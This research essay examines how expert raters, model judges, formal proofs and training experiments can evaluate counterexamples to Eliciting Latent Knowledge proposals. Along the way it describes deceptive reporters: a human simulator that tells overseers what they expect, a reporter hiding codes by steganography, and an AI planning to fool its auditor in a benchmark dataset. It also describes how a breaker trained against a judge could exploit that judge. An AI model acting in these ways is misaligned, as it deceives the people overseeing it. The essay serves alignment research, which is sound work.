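The failure of repeated repair probably carries over best to alignment proposals, because it doesn't depend on anything special about definitions. Suppose a builder proposes to reward a reporter whose answers help another model, to penalise contradictions, and to ask only about the vault. A breaker objects that the reporter could hide a code in its answers about the dark side of the moon, but the proposal already rules that out by allowing only questions about the vault. A model that must make a repair anyway might ban questions about astronomy, then questions about geology, while the reporter can still hide a code in a consistent story about the thief.

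The ELK game might hold up better over many rounds because the builder can reply that nobody will ask about the moon, provided the builder can tell when an objection is wrong. Needless repairs also do more harm in ELK than in a definition. They only make a definition clumsy, as with the 95-word definition of "friend", but each extra penalty on a reporter may require more computation during training, and an ELK solution can add very little.

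The 32% figure is much harder to transfer to alignment proposals. People can judge the poker counterexample by intuition, because anyone who speaks the language knows that poker is a game, and the case only has to exist. A counterexample to an alignment proposal also has to explain why training would select the bad behaviour, and nobody has reliable intuitions about what gradient descent will find. A model therefore has more chances to go wrong. If it got each of the four parts of a counterexample right 80% of the time, independently, it would get all four right only 41% of the time.

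On the other hand, every ELK proposal so far has failed in the worst case, so there has always been a valid counterexample to find, while a good definition of "mistake" may have few counterexamples left. Worst-case reasoning also lets the breaker use far-fetched situations, while Drucker and Mahowald asked for realistic ones. And a model may remember the human simulator from its training data and apply it correctly to a proposal it has never seen. It is therefore unclear whether even the same model's success rate on ELK proposals would be above or below 32%.

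The study also doesn't show that models are worse at this than people. Nobody asked philosophers to write counterexamples under the same conditions, and Drucker and Mahowald acknowledge that a fair comparison would need this. Philosophers have improved their definitions over long periods, but they might not do any better in ten quick rounds. If the five raters had judged each other's first attempts, they might have rejected many of those too.

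For ELK, there is one account of how long this work took a person. The researcher who suggested asking about hypothetical sensors spent about five hours learning the ELK report, then about an hour producing the proposal and a counterexample to it. The result was rough, and Christiano later helped clarify it. The researcher had a strong background in machine learning and alignment, but didn't feel the final hour drew on it much. This is a single success, so it doesn't show how often people spend six hours and find nothing.

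Stronger models have also been released since the study. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model when Drucker and Mahowald did the work, and some models in the mixed chains were already well behind it. Opus's rate was 36% in self-play, against 21% for the mixed chains. This gap probably reflects Opus's greater ability, though mixing different models may also have lowered the rate.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) gives another reason to expect improvement. It ranked models by how well they judge philosophical arguments, and each company's newer and larger models usually did better than its older and smaller ones. For example, GPT-5 ranked above GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 above Claude Opus 3. Newer models could have done worse, because training a model to please its users can harm its judgement. Judging an argument is a different task from inventing a counterexample, but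 both require noticing when a case doesn't support the claim made about it.

A current model would therefore probably do better than 32% on the early rounds. The later rounds are harder to predict, because a stronger model would also write better repairs, leaving fewer flaws to find. The study was small, with sixty counterexamples and five raters. Someone could repeat it with a current model and have philosophers write half of the counterexamples. ARC's prize entries would be good targets for the same test on alignment proposals, although a model may have been trained on the answers.

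## Judging counterexamples with human experts and model judges

A researcher who asks a language model for fifty counterexamples to an ELK proposal has to grade them without an answer key. Whether a given training strategy would produce the human simulator is a conceptual question, which means that it has no accessible ground truth and people make progress on it by weighing arguments.

Philosophers haven't settled whether utilitarianism is true, but its supporters and opponents largely agree on which objections to it are serious. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* is based on the idea that people can grade an argument more reliably than the conclusion it supports, especially when they know the context. For example, one objection to utilitarianism is that it runs into trouble if the universe contains infinite amounts of happiness. This is a sensible objection to the bare theory, but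 nearly irrelevant if the person defending it has limited it to finite cases. Similarly, an objection about careless labellers may defeat one alignment proposal but be irrelevant to another that assumes perfect labels.

### The LMCA dataset

The dataset is called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Each entry has a position, which is a text that argues for something in a field such as ethics, decision theory or AI safety, and a critique that attacks it. Experts then rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several scales:

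| Rating | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the attacked claims were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |

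Raters also record whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and give it an overall rating. A critique can do well on one scale and badly on another. One with nine bad arguments and one devastating one keeps its full strength but scores badly on correctness, while one made up of true but irrelevant remarks scores well on correctness but has no effect on the position.

### Why centrality is multiplied by strength

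Many philosophers believe that nobody can derive a moral conclusion (an "ought") from purely descriptive premises (an "is"). One position in LMCA is an intended counterexample: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The better critique is that the second premise is a moral claim, because saying that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true includes saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Another critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only describes what she believes and could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations.

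Three experts rated both critiques, and Claude Opus 4 rated the first:

| Critique and rater | Centrality | Strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First premise, experts | 1 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.05 |
| First premise, Opus 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second premise, experts | 1 | 1 | 0.95–1 |

The two critiques are equally central, because the position would fail if either premise contained a hidden moral claim, but only the second critique shows that a premise does. Multiplying centrality by strength therefore gives about 0 for the first critique and 1 for the second. This product estimates how much a reader who had found the position convincing should lower their confidence in it, and raters use it as a starting point for their overall rating.

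In the rubric's example, a position argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z, so Z is 75% likely. A critique that refuted X would reduce the probability of Z to 50%, a fall of one third, so the centrality of attacking X is 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 1/2, and the product of centrality and strength is 1/6. This matches a direct calculation, since Z is then 62.5% likely, one sixth less than 75%.

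Another reason to multiply the scores is that raters often can't distinguish centrality from strength. Suppose a critic says that a voting system is bad because it fails a vital criterion. The system does fail it, but the criterion is unimportant. One rater might say that the critic attacked the whole system but did little damage, for a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another might say that the critic refuted a minor claim, for a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. The product is 0.1 either way, so the LMCA raters didn't try to reconcile the separate scores.

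Opus 4 noted that the first premise was grammatically descriptive, which mostly answers the critique. But it then wrongly accepted the critique, reasoning that hiding an "ought" in a premise is a well-known fallacy. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* describes this as one of the model's largest errors, but of a fairly typical kind, where it reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. A model judge could easily make the same mistake with ELK. The human simulator is a famous objection that applies to most proposals, so a judge might accept it against a proposal that had ruled it out.

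### Using the rubric on alignment proposals

Several of the rubric's rules would work well for judging a breaker. A critique gets little or no credit for saying only that a position doesn't justify its claims, or for citing what most philosophers think. It gets no credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position obviously knows it already. An ELK critique that says only that the AI may use alien concepts would probably get no credit under this rule, since ARC's contest told entrants to assume that. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. Christiano and colleagues ask roughly the same of a breaker who attacks a whole family of strategies.

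Other rules in the rubric are less suited to grading a breaker. A critique that points out an obvious loophole in an alignment technique gets a high rating even if the builder could easily patch it. In the builder–breaker game, such a critique is worth much less than one that survives the patch. Raters also ignore whether they had heard a critique before, so a known objection can score 1. The rubric also doesn't specifically require an explanation of why training would select the bad behaviour. An expert on ELK would mark a story down for lacking one, but a model judge would probably need an explicit instruction to do so. Anyone who uses this rubric to grade a breaker should add that instruction, and separately record how many versions of the proposal an objection defeats and whether it is new.

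### How well the experts agree

The 2025 paper describes 442 positions, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Both versions have only about 1.5 ratings per critique. Emery Cooper, a researcher who works on conceptual questions, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so a model that does well on LMCA mostly agrees with one person's ratings.

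Four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were supposed to change a rating only in response to an argument, not just because the others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three stayed large. In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. This is good evidence that people can grade an argument without first settling the question it is about.

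The paper measures error with a weighted average in which the overall rating counts for half, the product of centrality and strength for a fifth, and the other scales for the rest. Opus 4's rating of the Aunt Dahlia critique has an error of 0.73 against Cooper's. On the critiques that all six people rated, each person's first ratings had an error between 0.064 and 0.149 against the final average, and GPT-5's had an error of 0.153. So GPT-5, the best model judge at the time, was about as inaccurate as the least accurate person before discussion. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the final average is the average of their own revised ratings.

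Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings before the meetings, with the best model judges' verdicts available. This cut her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She felt that nearly all of the benefit came from looking again rather than from the models.

The raters disagreed most often about what a text meant and how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Model-written critiques made this worse, because a model would sometimes make a correct point, seemingly by accident, and then show that it hadn't understood the point. For example, a model might object to an ELK proposal on the grounds that the reporter could use steganography, then explain that the reporter would do this to hide the message from the helper model. But the objection only works if the helper can read the message. One rater might give credit for the initial objection, while another might decide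 that the explanation shows the model never had an argument.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* suggests using positions that call for longer, more explicit critiques, because readers can't as easily read a sophisticated argument into such critiques. This supports asking a breaker for all four parts of a counterexample, since a judge who has to find the reason for selection in the text is less likely to supply it from memory.

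### How well models judge arguments

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA with two other tests. One checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for instance whether it ever assigns a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone. The other consists of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the others 20% each. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing.

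In August 2026 the highest score was 73.6, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Cooper and colleagues put the realistic maximum at about 91. Human ratings are noisy, so they expect even a perfect judge to score only about 85 on LMCA, and the index then works out as

$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. From this trend, Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start to saturate around August 2027. The decision theory questions are already nearly saturated, since Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right, so most of the remaining room for improvement is in judging arguments and staying consistent.

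Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures only how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a judge can score high even if its ratings are wrong in absolute terms. If the experts rate three critiques 0, 0.2 and 0.4, a judge that rates them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 has a perfect correlation. Leniency like that of Opus 4.5, which accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as philosophers did, therefore might not lower the score. This may not matter to a researcher who wants to read a breaker's best five stories out of fifty, but it matters a lot to one who wants to know whether any of the fifty is good. That researcher would need experts to rate a sample to show how good a story is when the judge rates it 0.7.

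A judge could also do fairly well on LMCA by recognising who wrote each critique. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. The raters weren't shown the source of a critique, but it was often obvious. When a language model writes all the candidates, as a breaker would, this cue is useless, and a judge that relied on it would do worse than its LMCA score suggests.

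### Grading a new counterexample

LMCA can also help to grade arguments that no expert has seen. For example, if experts have rated three critiques of a position, one model can write a fourth, and a second model can rate it after reading the rubric, the three critiques and their ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that this gives fairly accurate ratings. They hope to extend the index, which so far covers only how well models judge arguments, to how well they write them.

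This would be easy to set up for ELK, although nobody seems to have done it. Take the proposal to penalise a reporter's computation time. The rated examples could be:

- a full account of how simulating a human could be faster than honest translation, which would get a high rating;
- a complaint that labellers make mistakes, which is central but fails because the proposal assumes perfect labels;
- a warning that the AI might be deceptive, which is too generic to count.

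These examples would show the judge how strict to be and what the proposal assumes. They could also mislead the judge into giving a high rating to anything that resembles the first example and a low rating to a valid objection of a new kind.

### A fine-tuned judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests whether expert ratings can make a model a better judge. It uses Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. Models normally write out their reasoning before rating an LMCA critique, and researchers average several attempts. Here, Qwen had to answer immediately with a single digit from 0 to 9, and the researchers averaged the digits, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each one. Answering this way made Qwen only slightly less accurate, and it let the researchers train Qwen on the ratings alone, without examples of expert reasoning.

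They trained the model to spread its probability in a bell curve around the expert's rating, so that small errors were penalized much less than large ones. They didn't train on the average directly, because a model can get an average of 0.5 right by splitting its probability between the top and bottom of the scale.

The untrained model was bad at recognising worthless critiques. On one set of held-out data, the expert had rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or below:

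| | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Number of critiques | 58 | 42 |
| Average rating before training | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Rated 0.9 or higher before training | 29% | 10% |
| Rated 0.9 or higher after training | 0% | 0% |

Training also closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8 in ranking critiques, even with too little training. In a follow-up on one dataset, the ranking error was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after the shorter run, and 0.053 after a run four times as long. The longer run used only 262 rated critiques. If alignment proposals are similar, a few hundred expert ratings of counterexamples might be enough to improve a judge noticeably.

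Model judges may overrate fluent, confident model prose, which could explain part of the difference between the 29% and the 10%, but the way LMCA was built could also explain some of it. Its creators had models write many critiques, had the best model judges rate them, and then drew on the critiques that these judges disagreed about or rated highly, including some rated highly by mistake. A worthless model-written critique was therefore more likely to enter the dataset if it was the kind that model judges overrate. The selection was fairly weak, though, and nobody had aimed it at Qwen in particular. Qwen also rated both kinds of worthless critique far too highly, giving the human-written ones an average of 0.62.

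The researchers then reworded the critiques. Ratings hardly changed, even for the untrained model, and the trained model kept its advantage. So the improvement doesn't come from memorising particular phrases, though a judge could still rely on something that survives rewording, such as a confident structure or a familiar type of objection. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five sets. The researchers suspect that they stopped training too early. Longer training reduced the error on translations further, but they tried it on only one set, where the trained model was already better than the untrained one.

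### Filtering and training with a judge

Anyone who generates many counterexamples and keeps the ones a judge scores highly will recreate the same selection effect. Suppose a breaker writes 1,000 stories, of which 50 are good and 950 are worthless, and the judge gives a score of at least 0.9 to every good story and to 29% of the worthless ones. About 326 stories pass that threshold, and only 15% of them are good. If the judge passes 10% of the worthless stories instead, 145 stories pass and about a third are good.

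A judge with the trained model's record of 0 errors out of 58 would do much better, but the sample is too small to rule out a 5% error rate. A judge with that error rate would still make no errors in a sample of 58 about one time in twenty, and it would pass 48 worthless stories along with the 50 good ones.

Using the judge's ratings as a reward for training the breaker is more dangerous than using them as a filter. A filter only selects from what the breaker already writes, whereas training makes the breaker write more of whatever the judge rates highly. A trick that fools the judge once in a thousand attempts can then become common. For ELK, the trick might be a story with all four parts labelled and a small calculation, but no real reason for training to prefer the bad reporter. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes optimising models against such judges as a natural next step,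 and expects this kind of exploitation to be a major challenge.

Shao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in mathematics by adding a model that checked whether reported errors were real, but that model had learned from experts who could tell whether a step in a proof was valid. Experts disagree about whether counterexamples to alignment proposals are valid. At a minimum, developers would need human experts to rate new samples of the breaker's counterexamples throughout training. If the judge's ratings keep rising and the experts' ratings don't, the breaker has probably learned to raise the judge's ratings without producing better counterexamples.

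### Judging whole proposals

In another test, models judge which of two safety research proposals is better. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 experiment proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal individually, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

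At first, they agreed about as often as a coin toss would. When Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, the agreement rate was 53%. It rose to 68% if they counted only revised preferences in which the first researcher had strong confidence. It would be easy to credit discussion with the whole gain, but the detailed figures don't support that:

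| First researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion helped only the minority of judgements that people were confident about. Overall, agreement between the pairs fell slightly. Two people who talk may move towards each other and away from the other pair. A team that grades counterexamples should therefore ask raters how confident they are, and not rely on discussion alone for a trustworthy grade.

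Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores were higher for the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the rest were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% are comparable, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. The models seem to have given too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the researchers had told them not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A judge of counterexamples could similarly reward a story for following the instructions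 in the breaker's prompt instead of for defeating the proposal. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places, so anyone using a model to compare two counterexamples should try both orders.

General ability didn't seem to help much. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. In contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 did well in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which measured how efficiently models choose and interpret experiments on open-ended AI research tasks. The model needed less than half as much computing power for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same result. But models in *TasteVal* could see how each experiment turned out, while a breaker gets no such feedback unless a proof or an experiment can settle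 whether its counterexample holds.

### Preferring a proposal and finding its flaw

A low score on TASTE doesn't show that a model would be a bad breaker. Researchers prefer one proposal to another partly because it is more important, more novel or easier to carry out, and none of these qualities affects whether a counterexample is valid. People weighed them differently in 21% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed. Someone might reasonably prefer a proposal with a known flaw to a sound but trivial one. And since every ELK proposal so far has failed in the worst case, a model could explain each failure correctly and still be unable to identify which proposal deserves more work.

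Some of the other disagreements would also arise when people rate counterexamples. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. The largest group, at 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Raters would have the same trouble deciding whether gradient descent would find the bad reporter in a counterexample. Worst-case reasoning makes this decision a little easier, because raters only have to agree that gradient descent plausibly could find it.

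One reader of the study complained that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to give a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The reader also thought that Fable 5 had written very little reasoning and hadn't been able to search the web. Another reader pointed out that the researchers could discuss their judgements while the models couldn't. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a good reasoning model should gain more from extra thinking than from a staged discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, so the reported score may understate what it could do.

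Time would be a bigger problem for ELK. LMCA's raters took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique, but the researcher who proposed hypothetical sensors needed five hours just to learn the ELK report. A rater who knows the report well would still have to work out, for example, whether a reporter could hide a code in a consistent story with less computation than honest answers require. If that took half an hour per counterexample, four people who each rated 100 would need 200 hours in total, before any discussion. Researchers could save some of this time by using model judges, as LMCA did, to find the cases the judges disagree about, and giving those to the experts first. They would also need to check a random sample of the rest, because judges trained on similar text may agree and be wrong.

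## Checking a counterexample by proof or experiment

Experts and model judges can only rate how convincing they find a counterexample. A computer-checked proof or a training run can sometimes settle part of the question without relying on anyone's opinion of the argument. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by which of these tools people can use to evaluate it.

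Work is easiest to evaluate when it improves a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. Ordinary science takes more interpretation, but experiments and formal methods (mathematics and logic) still resolve many disagreements. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, and Carlsmith considers their record of telling good work from bad this way fairly weak. These categories depend on how people can check an idea, not on how hard it was to think of. Carlsmith doesn't count relativity as conceptual research, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because it made testable predictions. Topics can also change category. As AI has improved, researchers have been able to test ideas about deceptive models that they could once only discuss.

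One commenter thought that this understates how much experiments depend on conceptual work. The commenter had found two figures for how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures. The commenter thought one of the experiments had measured something other than what the experimenters believed. Carlsmith replied that people could test this explanation once somebody had proposed it. Another commenter said the only distinction that matters is whether progress is easy or hard to verify. Carlsmith accepted this, but thought that experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make progress easy to verify.

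A third objection resembles ELK. Carlsmith suggested training an AI on problems that people can check, testing it on slightly harder ones, and using the results to predict its performance on problems that nobody can check. The commenter pointed out that an AI trained to evaluate alignment research might learn to recognise what looks good to humans. It would then pass both stages but fail on the problems that nobody can check.

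An ELK counterexample falls into more than one of Carlsmith's groups. Whether some bad reporter fits all the labels is a mathematical question, if someone defines the terms. Experiments can test whether training selects that reporter, at least for models small enough to train. Whether the test case is fair to the proposal is still a matter for argument.

### Disproving a claim by computer

Suppose a proposal implies that every object $x$ of some type has a property $P$. To disprove this, a breaker needs only one object that lacks the property:

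$$\neg\,\forall x\, P(x) \iff \exists x\, \neg P(x)$$

The absolute value function disproves the claim that every continuous function is differentiable, because it is continuous but has a corner at zero. To check this in a proof language such as Lean, the breaker writes the negated claim, names the function, and proves that it is continuous but not differentiable at zero. The computer then checks every step, so an invalid argument fails even if it is fluent.

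*Learning to Disprove* trains two models, a proposer and a prover, to find counterexamples and prove them correct. Their training set has about 575,000 practice problems, made by removing conditions from about 322,000 proved theorems. Suppose a theorem states that $C$ holds whenever $H_1$ and $H_2$ do. With $H_1$ removed, the models must find a case where $H_2$ holds and $C$ doesn't. There may be no such case, because $C$ may follow from $H_2$ alone.

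At first, a model fails most hard problems and learns nothing from them, so the researchers added partial credit. Any counterexample to the weakened statement must violate $H_1$, or the original theorem would apply to it. The models therefore earned a smaller reward for proving that their proposed counterexample violated $H_1$, even if they couldn't prove the rest. On 3,000 practice problems held back for testing, this raised the first-attempt success rate from about 43% to 49%.

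Partial credit would be less reliable for ELK. If someone removes a safeguard from a proposal and asks for a counterexample, a valid answer doesn't have to exploit the missing safeguard, because the complete proposal may be broken too. For example, a code hidden in a consistent story works whether or not developers penalise contradictions.

The researchers also tested the trained models on textbook counterexample problems, on faulty steps in proofs, and on faulty translations of theorems into Lean. These are the numbers of problems solved:

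| Test | Problems | Trained models, 1 attempt | Best other model, 1 attempt | Trained models, 9 attempts | Best other model, 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems | 1,058 | 222 | 127 | 302 | 224 |
| Proof steps | 3,000 | 213 | 144 | 295 | 234 |
| Translations | 3,000 | 174 | 111 | 313 | 249 |

The trained models solved 21% of the textbook problems on the first attempt. The researchers reported counts instead of rates because the tests contain mistakes, so some of the problems may have no solution. The models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger one often got simple calculations wrong, so a current frontier model would probably do much better. Even these low success rates are useful because a researcher can discard every failed attempt automatically. In the study of definitions, by contrast, philosophers rejected more than half of the counterexamples the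 model judge had accepted.

### A SmartVault small enough for Lean

The first ELK counterexample, in which two reporters agree on every training question and differ elsewhere, fits into a few lines of Lean:

```lean
inductive Situation
  | untouched | theft | fake

open Situation

def truth : Situation → Bool
  | untouched => true
  | theft => false
  | fake => false

def simulator : Situation → Bool
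  | untouched => true
  | theft => false
  | fake => true

theorem counterexample : ∃ r : Situation → Bool,
    r untouched = truth untouched ∧
    r theft = truth theft ∧
    r fake ≠ truth fake :=
  ⟨simulator, rfl, rfl, by decide⟩
```

The file lists three situations and whether the diamond is really in the vault in each. The theorem is that some reporter `r` answers correctly in the two training situations and incorrectly when a fake replaces the diamond. The last line supplies the human simulator as that reporter. Lean computes the simulator's answers and confirms all three conditions.

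This disproves only the claim that every reporter that fits the labels is honest, which no sensible builder would make. The reporter that outputs "banana" in 2022 would disprove it just as well. The builder hoped that training would find the honest reporter, and the file contains nothing about training.

A breaker could add a rule for how training selects a reporter, such as choosing the shortest one that fits the labels. If the breaker then assigned the direct translator a length of 60 and the human simulator a length of 40, Lean would confirm that the rule selects the human simulator, but the numbers would be made up. The Game of Life argument is a better candidate for a formal proof because the game's rules are exact. Lean could check that a length proportional to the number of cells eventually exceeds one that grows more slowly, but not that the length of an honest translation grows that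 way in a network trained on camera footage.

People can also make mistakes when they write a claim in Lean. The translation problems in the table came from correct theorems that a model had turned into unprovable Lean statements. When the trained models disproved one of these statements, the proof was valid but the original theorem was still true. They did this 313 times, with nine attempts per problem. These disproofs help find bad translations, but a breaker who disproved a mistranslated alignment proposal would have refuted a claim the builder never made.

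The mistake can be a single symbol. The statement that some case satisfies $H$ but not $C$ is $\exists x,\ H(x) \land \neg C(x)$. If someone writes "implies" instead of "and", any case that fails $H$ makes the statement true, so the "counterexample" may have nothing to do with the claim. Experts make such mistakes too. The researchers thank Terry Ding in their acknowledgements for pointing out an error in their formulation of the counterexample target.

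Lean may verify that a counterexample exists without verifying the one the breaker proposed. In *Learning to Disprove*, the prover sometimes used a different object from the one suggested. The claim is false either way, but the proposer may get credit for a bad suggestion, and a builder may try to fix the wrong problem. A breaker can avoid this by stating the theorem about a named object, such as `simulator`, instead of stating only that some reporter is a counterexample.

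### Building the test case

Researchers can find out what training selects by building a small version of the test case and training a model in it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) did this with the SmartVault. The vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an object in the list. Some lines of code act as a robber and others as a protector. The program then takes three measurements: how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond".

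The measurements always match the truth in the trusted examples, but they may not in the others. For instance, the robber may take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault always report the right shine and print "Diamond". The researchers know whether the diamond is in the list, but the training methods don't use that information outside the trusted examples. The aim is to train a model that gives real successes higher scores than faked ones. An overall result of 0.5 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every real success above every faked one.

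Four techniques did better on the vault dataset than simple baselines such as training on the trusted examples alone, but none matched a model trained on the true answers. Another dataset contains stories about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes plans to fool its auditor instead of making the money. Probes that Roger and colleagues trained on the trusted stories scored significantly below 0.5 on this dataset, so they tended to rate faked successes higher than real ones.

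That run confirms that training on trustworthy cases can produce a bad reporter, but it doesn't quite confirm the human simulator explanation. A reporter that had learned only to predict the auditor's findings should give real and faked successes about the same score, because the auditor is satisfied in both cases. These probes must have picked up something else that happened to rank the two in the wrong order. As with the neurotransmitters, someone has to work out what the experiment measured.

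In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 models to answer correctly when "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" was. In one of the 12 datasets, for example, the model learned to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal computation using only Alice's questions.

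On those questions, the correct answer and the answer the model will give are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. Bob's questions show which it learned. The best method mostly tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance it recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

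The probe recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, or 75% when trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. In the harder test, the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling was 0.87, so 75% corresponds to a score of about 0.79. Results varied widely, and on science questions the same method recovered only 40%.

This supports a builder's hope that training tends to find the truth, but it isn't strong evidence against the human simulator. The models had learned much about the world before the researchers taught them Bob's mistakes, and the extra training changed them only slightly. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, whereas a human simulator has to model how people reason. And the breaker can still suppose a predictor whose concepts don't match human ones, and these models probably don't resemble such a predictor.

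### When a method passes one test and fails the next

Another elicitation method did well in its first tests. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a probe that needs no human labels. It searches a model's activations for a feature that gives confident, opposite answers to a statement and its negation. To test the probe when a model's output was unreliable, the researchers began the prompt with incorrectly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

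Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested this probe and others under less favourable conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one experiment, a method had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, after a prompt in which a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The character's agreement lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5, and a change of tense by less than 2. A character's opinion evidently affects these methods more than the way a solution is written, which fits the worry behind the human simulator.

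Nearly every method sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were true. In another test, the methods assigned about as much confidence to political opinions as to the answers to maths problems.

Canavan and colleagues also gave a plausible argument that the probe would fail in two cases, and it turned out to be right about one. The probe uses two versions of each statement, one followed by "yes" and one by "no", and subtracts the average effect of each word. If every statement in the training set is false, "yes" is always wrong and "no" is always right, so subtracting the averages should remove the information about truth along with the effect of the words. The same should happen if every statement is true. The probe did get significantly worse with only correct maths solutions, but with only incorrect ones it did about as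 well as on a balanced set, or better. The argument seems equally good in both cases, so a judge who saw nothing else would have had little reason to accept it for one and reject it for the other.

### Why a good run doesn't refute a worst-case story

One training run that meets a worst-case proposal's conditions and produces a bad reporter is enough to refute the proposal, but a run that produces an honest reporter shows only that the proposal worked in that situation.

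Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple number comparisons and used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. The probe scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Someone who tested only the larger model might have concluded that the method worked.

More runs help only to a limited extent. With a 1% failure rate, 100 independent runs would all miss the failure about 37% of the time. Even thousands of runs would only measure how often the failure happens under the conditions tested, and ELK stories are often about predictors far more capable than any researchers can study safely, or about concepts no current model has. Successful runs count for more if the builder claims only that a proposal will probably work, which Demski allows.

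A bad run can also prove less than it seems to. Canavan and colleagues admit that some of their datasets, such as the one that mixes maths with political opinions, aren't very realistic. A builder could fairly say that a failure there breaks an assumption of the proposal. The breaker can explain away any good run by saying that the model was too small. It would help if both stated beforehand which result would count against them. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed that experts who disagree about AI risk do something similar by designing an experiment together, making different predictions, and agreeing in advance that the loser would concede publicly.

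*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that nobody can safely deploy a dangerous AI to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers study substitutes, such as weaker models or tests of honesty, and then have to judge how relevant the results are. They also have to judge how independent the results are, because ten experiments that share a mistaken assumption may provide little more evidence than one. Agents that run the experiments may add their own mistakes. In one example, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

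### Why Anthropic's automated researchers didn't work on ELK

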